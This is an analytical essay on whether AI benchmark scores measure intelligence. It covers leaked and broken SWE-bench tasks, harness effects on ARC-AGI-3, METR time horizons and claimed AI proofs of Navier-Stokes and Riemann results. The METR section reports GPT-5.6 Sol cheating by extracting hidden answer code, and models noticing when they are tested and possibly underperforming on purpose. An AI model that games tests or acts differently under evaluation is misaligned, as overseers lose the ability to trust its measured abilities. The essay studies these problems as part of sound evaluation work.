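Researchers usually compare benchmark scores and infer that the system with the higher score is more intelligent, instead of applying the criteria for intelligence directly. Psychologists make similar inferences from IQ tests and school examinations, and they ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the quality it claims to measure. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that no single check can establish this. Researchers have to work out what else should be true if the test measures that quality, then test whether it is. For example, scores on a test of general intelligence should predict how well a system does on unfamiliar tasks, and should hardly change when someone rewords the questions.

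An AI system's benchmark score can rise because the system has become more intelligent, but also because the questions leaked, its developers trained it for that test, or it cheated. Faulty questions, better software around the model and more money per attempt can also change the score. Even a sound score may support only a narrow claim. A high score in programming, for example, is better evidence of a system's programming ability than of its general intelligence.

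### Leaked and faulty questions

Contamination is easy to correct for if someone knows which questions leaked. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 questions were in a model's training data, and the model answered all 20 correctly. If its overall score is 60, it got 40 of the 80 clean questions right, or 50%. More generally, if a share $c$ of the questions leaked and the model got a share $r$ of those right, an overall score of $s$ gives a clean score of

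$$\frac{s - cr}{1 - c}$$

If the model got only 80% of the leaked questions right, its clean score would be 55%. A rival that had seen none of the questions and scored 57% would be better in either case, despite its lower published score, as long as the leaked questions were about as hard as the others.

Researchers seldom know which questions leaked, because training data are enormous and may contain a question translated or reworded. They have to look for indirect signs, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the code as it was before the repair, then writes its own repair, which must pass hidden tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024 after experts had checked 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, and AI companies soon reported their scores on it with almost every major release.

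Progress later slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. The most common flaw was a test that rejected correct repairs. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features nobody had asked for.

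The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no system could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%, so the slowdown was weak evidence that models had stopped improving.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a new setting that the tests required but the problem description left out. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem. For some problems, each model could recite the original fix or details of the description word for word. This shows that problems had leaked, but not how much the leaks raised scores. If memory explains all 31 of GPT-5.2's solutions, it added about six points to the model's score, as much as the six months of progress.

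OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but by July 2026 it had audited that benchmark too. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) in one review, and engineers found 249 (34.1%) in another. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

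A model that passed every sound task and failed every broken one would score between 66% and 73%. To score 80.3%, a model had to pass 587 tasks, including at least 56 to 105 broken ones, depending on how many tasks are broken. This was possible partly because some flaws raise scores. The engineers found that the main problem in 9.4% of tasks was a test that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. Models may have passed some of the other broken tasks by guessing luckily, remembering the answer or looking it up.

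In an experiment by Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, Claude Opus 4.8 looked up 63% of its successful repairs in the project's history or on the web, according to the software blog Hyrax (2026). When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. It would have fallen to about 32% if the model had been unable to solve any of the problems it had looked up, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of them without doing so, though it might have remembered some answers from training. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because of such copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

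Whether this copying makes the score invalid depends on what the score is meant to show. A programmer who finds an existing repair and uses it has done the job well, so the higher score may be a fair guide to how useful the model is, but it is a poor guide to whether the model could repair a fault that nobody has repaired before.

### Training for the test

Scores can also rise without any leak if developers train a model on thousands of similar problems. Schools have the same problem. In 1991 Daniel Koretz and colleagues studied an American school district that had replaced its standard mathematics test. Scores dropped by about half a school year, then recovered over four years as teachers got used to the new test. When the researchers gave pupils the old test again, they scored about half a school year lower than earlier pupils had. Much of the recovery was therefore specific to the new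 test.

AI developers have a strong reason to concentrate on tasks that a computer can mark, because these are the easiest tasks for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all of which mostly cover programming and mathematics. It found no clear acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models cannot use external tools, possibly because developers have not concentrated on that kind of task. The test also has little data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

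This kind of training can produce real skill, but, as Chollet's definition implies, the score is then weaker evidence of how easily the model could learn something else.

### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores on the same day

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to measure that ability. In the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, each puzzle is a small turn-based game without instructions. Players have to work out the goal and what the controls do. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried it on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%.

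In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with another, called the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for different amounts of reasoning, with the total cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
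| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. OpenAI had already found that these two features improved scores. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with both features enabled.

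The harness affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did, and the best results were also among the cheapest. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The article also corrects a widely repeated comparison, which The Next Web had itself published, of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% in that harness. The improvement is still very large, and the choice of harness cannot explain it.

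Which harness is fairer depends on what people want to compare. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But the human players didn't need written notes to remember what they had just been thinking. The adapter is arguably closer to human conditions, and it is closer to how people use these models.

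ARC-AGI-3 also records how many actions a player needs, which makes it one of the few benchmarks that partly measure learning efficiency. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here. Astra also wrote compact notes on the positions of objects and the rules for moving them, in a shorthand it made up for each game. The notes are some evidence for economy of concepts, though they don't show how the network itself works.

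However, the number of actions doesn't count what a model learned from similar games during training.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" the test. ARC Prize agrees that Astra met the test's challenge, which is to work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves and reach a goal without instructions. It calls this "meaningful progress towards generalization", but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Unlike much human work, the test's games have fixed rules and clear endings. ARC Prize had said when it released the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise its standard after Astra's success.

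### Cheating and METR's time horizons

METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It records how long skilled people take over each task, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The number $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. If $k$ is 1 and $h$ is 12 hours, the model will succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks. A 12-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably replace a person for 12 hours.

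The measurement becomes less certain as models approach the hardest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before*. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Timothy B. Lee, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

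Cheating made the result for GPT-5.6 Sol even less certain. When METR (2026) tested the model in June, it cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same kind of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

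| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap is about a year and a half of progress. Each of the three ways of scoring the cheating attempts has a drawback. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding them leaves no results for several of the longest tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model for finding faults in the test, which is a real ability but not the one METR wanted to measure.

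METR does not treat any of these numbers as a robust measurement because they depend too much on one scoring decision. It relied instead on less precise evidence, from other benchmarks and the long-term trend, to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. It might be more careful than usual, or do worse on purpose if a high score could have unwelcome consequences. METR observed that Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of being aware of testing than GPT-6 Astra. These signs weaken the assumption that a model will behave in use as it does in a test, especially when the test concerns its conduct rather than its skill, though they don't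 show that a particular score is wrong.

### Why scores rise together

A better model usually does better on many unrelated tests, which leaks and cheating cannot easily explain. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a single factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in public models' scores on a range of standard benchmarks. A leak in one benchmark would raise only the scores on that benchmark and close copies of it.

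The Epoch Capabilities Index depends on this pattern. It gives each model a capability, $C$, and each benchmark a difficulty, $D$, and a slope, $a$, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

If $a$ is 1, a model with a capability of 2 should score about 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and about 27% on one of difficulty 3. Epoch AI fits all these values together so that the expected scores match the actual ones as closely as possible. No model needs a score on every benchmark, because two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models and benchmarks. The formula does not set the scale, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

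A single number can summarise a model's benchmark scores well only if models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on the others. If every pair among ten benchmarks has a correlation of $r$, the best single factor accounts for $(1 + 9r)/10$ of the variation in scores. That is 82% when the correlation is 0.8. With no correlation it falls to 10%, which is no more than one benchmark's share, and an overall index would be almost useless.

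Because benchmark scores share a common factor, a model with a much higher index is probably better at a wide range of the things that benchmarks test, and it will probably do better on a similar test it has not yet taken. This is strong evidence against the view that all recent progress consists of tricks for particular benchmarks.

A single factor can account for most of the variation in models' scores even if no single mechanism produces all the abilities tested. Among children of different ages, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both depend on age. Training computation could play the same role among models. Suppose that ten skills use ten separate mechanisms, and that each score is the sum of a shared effect of training computation, with a variance of 4, and an independent effect specific to that skill, with a variance of 1. Any two scores would have a correlation of 4/(4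 + 1) = 0.8, so a single factor would account for 82% of the variation. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, however, the scores would be uncorrelated.

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson raised a related objection to the general factor in human intelligence. He showed that a common factor can also arise when each test draws on a large random sample of small, independent abilities, because the samples overlap. To find out whether an AI model has a common mechanism, researchers need to change its internal representations and see whether several abilities change together, as Anthropic did with the J-space.

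Whether scores rise together because of one general mechanism or many separate ones may not matter much for forecasting. If developers keep using more computation and better training data, scores can continue to rise together in either case. The distinction matters more for tasks that resemble no existing benchmark, because a general mechanism might help with them while many separate ones might not.

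Which of two models is more capable can also depend on the field, and an overall score hides this. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra an overall index of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an index of 164. Astra scores 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167.

It's even harder to say how much more capable one model is than another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always stands for the same change in temperature. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. But METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic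 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

### Tests that separate the explanations

The simplest way to detect contamination is to write new questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand primary-school mathematics problems to match a public benchmark in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The best models of the time scored about the same on both sets, so memorisation explained little of their high scores on the public benchmark.

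Private questions stay useful for longer than public ones, though a company could still see them when it runs its model on them. The two can also give very different results. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one entrant in its ARC-AGI-3 competition found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict the official result.

Researchers can also change the names and numbers in an old mathematics problem. A system that understands the method should do about as well as before. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple went further and added a sentence that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. In a problem about picking kiwis, for example, they added that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Every model they tested did worse, some by more than half. Those models are now old, but altered questions can still show whether a system reached a correct answer in a correct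 way.

Games such as those in ARC-AGI-3 require a system to learn the rules during the test, so it cannot simply recall the answer, though it may have practised on similar games.

Testers also need to keep the budget and the harness the same. A system with a 10% chance of solving a problem has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. If a newer model gets 20 attempts and an older one gets one, their scores are weak evidence of which is better. It's harder to set an equal budget for people and machines. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, but estimates that the energy their brains used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Whether an AI system is cheaper than a person can depend on which figure is used.

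Most of these tests still use tasks that a computer can mark. Witkin criticises METR's tasks for this reason in *Against the METR graph*, citing METR's own list of how they differ from real work. The tasks involve no other people or AI agents and seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. He concludes that the time horizon gives almost no information about whether AI will replace human workers. That goes too far, since a system that fails at tidy programming tasks is unlikely to manage messy ones. However, success at tidy tasks is much weaker evidence that a system can manage messy ones.

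METR's latest update adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did less well when a task required judgment. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but both are closer than a programming test to deciding what research is worth doing.

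The most direct check is to give AI systems real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index. A model can therefore lead on the common factor and still fall short in an ordinary job.

Agents have also improved at real work. In a November update to its *Research acceleration* report, OpenAI (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. These gains weaken Naam's earlier reading of OpenAI's results as flat. The agents' abilities were uneven, however. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved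 writing code to run models for users.

Naam now argues more narrowly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks overstate the length of tasks AI can complete. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. Vague requests can explain part of such a gap. If 15% of requests are too vague for anyone to complete, a system has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusts the OpenAI figure for this problem. METR's times also come from generally skilled programmers, who may take up to ten times as long as someone who knows the field. But even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark horizons would be three to four times as long as Naam's estimates.

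## New discoveries as a test of intelligence

A model can't have memorised the answer to an unsolved problem, and its developers can't have trained it to produce that answer, so unsolved problems avoid one of the main weaknesses of benchmarks. They are also genuinely hard, at least when many experts have tried and failed to solve them.

However, a solution that seems new may already be largely or entirely in the literature. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, explained that GPT-5 had found solutions other people had already published. He had marked the problems as open only because he didn't know of those papers, so finding them was useful.

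A claimed discovery is therefore strong evidence of intelligence only if it passes several checks:

- Correctness: the result is true and answers the question that people had asked.
- Novelty: nobody had already found it or supplied the main idea.
- Human contribution: the system did the hard parts itself, instead of the people who chose the problem and the approach.
- Attempts and cost: the success wasn't one lucky result among a huge number of expensive failures.
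- Transfer: the same approach also works on other problems.

Companies mostly announce successes, so their announcements often give little information about the number of attempts. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set avoids this by fixing the problems and the budget in advance. Within that budget, AI solved 2 of the 68 problems, or about 3%. At that rate, a company that tried a thousand similar problems could announce about thirty new results without mentioning the other 970. Still, most professional mathematicians would probably solve none of the 68, so a 3% success rate isn't a sign of low intelligence.

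### OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to each of seven "Millennium Prize" problems, which it chose in 2000. One of them concerns the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = \nu \Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $f$ any outside force. The second equation means the fluid does not compress. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the velocity of a smooth three-dimensional flow can become infinite in a finite time.

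On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, in which it announced that an internal AI system had proved that this can happen. The proof concerns the equations with an outside force, but it also answers the Millennium Prize problem as Clay worded it. Clay's official description contains four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. According to A and B, a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever. According to C and D, some smooth force and smooth starting flow lead to a breakdown. OpenAI's system proved C and D, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*

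C and D do not contradict A and B, because a fluid might break down only when something pushes it. *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports that mathematicians objected to the result for this reason. They mainly wanted to know whether a fluid can break down on its own. In OpenAI's example the fluid starts at rest, so without the force it would never move.

The version with a force is still very hard. It is easy to write down a flow that reaches infinite speed and calculate the force that would produce it, but that force would normally become infinite too. OpenAI's system found a spiralling vortex that shrinks and speeds up in a way that makes the enormous terms in the equation cancel, leaving a smooth force.

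On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a proof that a fluid can break down without any outside force. If correct, the proof settles the question that OpenAI's result left open.

It is also harder to check whether the result was new because the two mathematicians had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI began its attempt after rumours spread that two Millennium problems had been solved. The rumour itself was useful because it suggested that present methods could solve such a problem. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it became public, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the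 pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) described the pair's result on a simpler set of fluid equations as an extension, with significant AI input, of an approach developed by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

OpenAI tried its model on all six unsolved Millennium problems and solved one, so the number of attempts is unusually clear. The number of agents grew from about 100 to as many as 10,000, which found the proof in 88 hours. They produced about 130 billion tokens, roughly as much text as a million long books, and cost millions of dollars to run. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

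### Hundreds of manuscripts and a disputed enzyme

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It warned that results without a version in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, could contain errors. A Lean version can also fail to prove the intended result if its statement differs from the problem or it relies on an extra assumption. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that mathematicians had recently found such faults in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs. The manuscripts are good evidence of breadth within mathematics, since one lucky method is unlikely to solve hundreds of different problems. But their number doesn't give a success rate, which also depends on how many problems the model failed to solve.

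In September, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, but this claim had a more basic problem. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the group may have given Claude the central idea. Claude could still have contributed something, but outsiders would need to compare the group's messages with Claude's answers to tell how much. Scientists now discuss unfinished work with AI models, so a model may already have been given a result that is still unpublished.

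### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers $s$ greater than 1 is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to all complex numbers except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann hypothesized that the real part of $s$ is ½ at all the remaining zeros.

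The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard formula for estimating that count is off by about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes below any number can never grow much faster than the square root of that number, which for a trillion is a million.

On 20 November 2026, the same day as his Navier-Stokes announcement with Buckmaster, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a normal paper. Press accounts of the proof's status conflict. An early Hindustan Times report, *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, suggested that checking could take weeks. Common Dreams, a political news site, still called the claim unverified after others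 had checked it.

The checks took about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof on 21 November. They confirmed four things:

1. The library already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
2. Dozens of people could compile Alpöge's code without errors.
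3. Two independent tools found that his theorem was exactly the library's statement.
4. Several proof checkers accepted every step.

The third point matters because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the claim at the top of a file, but not that the claim correctly states the famous problem. The fourth protects against faults in the checking software, since different programmers wrote the checkers in different languages. Two of the checkers have also been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is consistent.

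Michael Rubinstein (2026) checked the proof himself at the University of Waterloo and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Six checkers accepted it, and Andrew Sutherland at MIT separately confirmed both versions. Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before Alpöge's announcement, which gave people a reason to be suspicious, but a commercial interest can't affect these checks, and the theorem is almost certainly true.

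Mathematicians do not yet understand the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Olga Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gives a short derivation but leaves one essential bound unproved. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, as of December, no journal had published a complete human-readable account and the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. The institute's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a manuscript of more than 900 pages without AI, but says it is far from ready.

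Claude's share of the discovery is harder to determine. Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One step of that proof does not work for whole numbers, and Alpöge found a first version of the idea that could replace it. He says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he has not yet mastered some of the mathematics it used. The work took about six weeks. But Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out that Alpöge has not revealed his prompts or how much computation he used. The result therefore shows what a leading mathematician and Claude can do together, but is much weaker evidence of what Claude could do with an average mathematician or alone.

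The proof also covers a generalised hypothesis about a family of functions similar to the zeta function. This is evidence that the mathematical method is general, but not that the AI system is. Language models solved a wide variety of other open problems in the same year, which is better evidence that AI abilities transfer between problems, though most of these problems were in mathematics.

### Whether superintelligence has arrived

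Elon Musk said the proof showed that superintelligence had arrived, according to NDTV (2026). LeCun replied that this would be "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He pointed out that no car can yet drive itself anywhere in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds can learn to do in about 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old.

Musk judges intelligence by the hardest thing a system has done, while LeCun judges it by breadth, including physical skills, and by how efficiently a system learns. Musk's criterion is much too weak for superintelligence, because most definitions require superiority in almost every field. By his standard, Deep Blue would have come close in 1997. LeCun's examples are enough to rebut Musk, but they don't show that AI is far from superintelligence in purely mental work. Some definitions leave out physical skills, and a machine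 that drove badly but surpassed people at all science, law and management would still change the world.

A better example of a large gap in the system's ability comes from mathematics, its best subject. A person who proves a theorem can normally explain the proof to colleagues. Alpöge said he released only the code because he could not produce anything readable, even with Claude's help.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". He expects that AI will soon contribute more than anyone else to progress in nearly every field and automate AI research. Like LeCun, he uses breadth as his criterion, but he is making a forecast about coming models. Neither LeCun's list of things that present systems cannot do nor one proof in number theory settles whether that forecast is right.

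Yudkowsky makes a different argument, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He compares the proof to a private company producing a large amount of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a bomb but shows that the process works. He doesn't claim that superintelligence has arrived. When AI solved earlier problems, sceptics could say that people had noticed only the famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign decades in advance, so nobody chose it after seeing the result.

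This is a strong point, and experts had not expected the problem to be easy. In October 2026 Tao still suggested that people and AI together might make progress on it around 2050. Naming a problem in advance removes the suspicion that someone chose it afterwards, but it doesn't show that the problem is a good measure of general intelligence. People once thought chess was such a measure too. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

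### Why mathematics suits AI

Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Mathematics may be the best example, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's checker is a small program that tests whether each step follows from the rules. The test doesn't depend on why anyone took the step.

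Suppose a system has one chance in 10,000 of finding a proof on each attempt. With 10,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a checker can pick out the correct proof automatically. Testing 10,000 candidate drugs one at a time, at a week each, would take a biologist almost 200 years. If only one of the drugs worked and the test wrongly accepted 1% of the others, it would accept about a hundred useless drugs.

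Fast checking also makes reinforcement learning easier. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in a column in News India Times that AI has done best where there is plenty of data, quick feedback and a clear right answer. A cure for cancer requires years-long experiments on living bodies. A more intelligent system can shorten that wait only a little, but it could choose better experiments, so that fewer fail.

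A system's success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of how it would do in fields without such checks than a person's success would be. But the checker alone doesn't account for the success. There are far too many possible long proofs to try one by one, just as there are too many possible conversations in Block's example, so the system must have been very good at choosing which few to try.

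### New ideas or new combinations

In March 2026 Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had connected. The proof seems closer to the second. Its structure is fairly simple, according to the website *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026):

1. The proof limits how far a certain weighted count of primes can rise above its expected value. Over very long ranges of $x$, the excess is never much larger than $x^{1/2}$.
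2. A zero with a real part of, say, 0.6 would make the count swing by about $x^{0.6}$. When $x$ is $10^{20}$, that is a hundred times as large as $x^{1/2}$. There can therefore be no zeros with a real part above ½.
3. Apart from the negative even numbers, zeros come in mirror pairs around ½, so there are none below it either.

Mathematicians understand the second and third steps well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which uses long chains of "theta lifts", constructions that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Number theorists had used theta lifts for decades, but the length of the chain was surprising. Claude worked out that it is about the square root of $x$, so when $x$ is a trillion, the chain has about a million lifts.

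In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure how widely the proof draws on existing mathematics. He divided mathematics into 35 fields and compared five proofs in Lean, two of which involved AI. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Zador compares the proof to Deep Blue's brute-force search and notes that it seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. He is not a mathematician, and software assigned the fields, partly from file names. Alpöge expects much of the argument to prove unnecessary, so it may draw on fewer fields as people simplify it.

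Even if Zador is right, the proof may still contain new ideas, because new ideas are often combinations of old ones. Einstein described gravity as the curvature of space and time using a kind of geometry that Riemann had begun to develop in the 1850s. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring what the existing rules of a field allow, and changing the rules so that people can think things they could not think before. The Riemann proof is clearly an example of the first two. Whether it is also an example of the third depends on whether mathematicians find a concept in it that they can use elsewhere.

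### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss a possible limit that would matter more, the abstraction barrier, which they attribute to the DeepMind researcher Alexander Lerchner. People formed concepts such as force and mass from their experience of the world. A language model learns from text that already contains such concepts, so it might recombine them extremely well but be unable to form fundamentally new ones. In one thought experiment, developers train a huge model only on knowledge from before Newton. The model could learn Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's results on falling objects, but it is unclear whether it could ever arrive at Newton's mechanics, which explain both with the same laws.

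In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' movements very well. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. The formula that best matched its answers was nothing like Newton's law of gravity, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The model had learned to predict orbits without forming the concept that explains them.

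In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity from about thirty years of data on the real solar system. They trained a neural network on the data, then used a second program to search for a simple formula that matched the network's output. But they had built the ideas of force and mass, and two of Newton's laws of motion, into the network. People had therefore supplied the concepts before the machine found the law, as Lerchner's argument would predict.

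However, these were small networks, each trained on a single task, and neither result shows that the barrier is permanent. The network that learned modular addition formed a method based on angles even though its training data contained only sums. A system that can run experiments also doesn't depend entirely on other people's descriptions. The argument is strongest against models that learn only from text, and developers are already moving beyond those.

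### Models that know only the past

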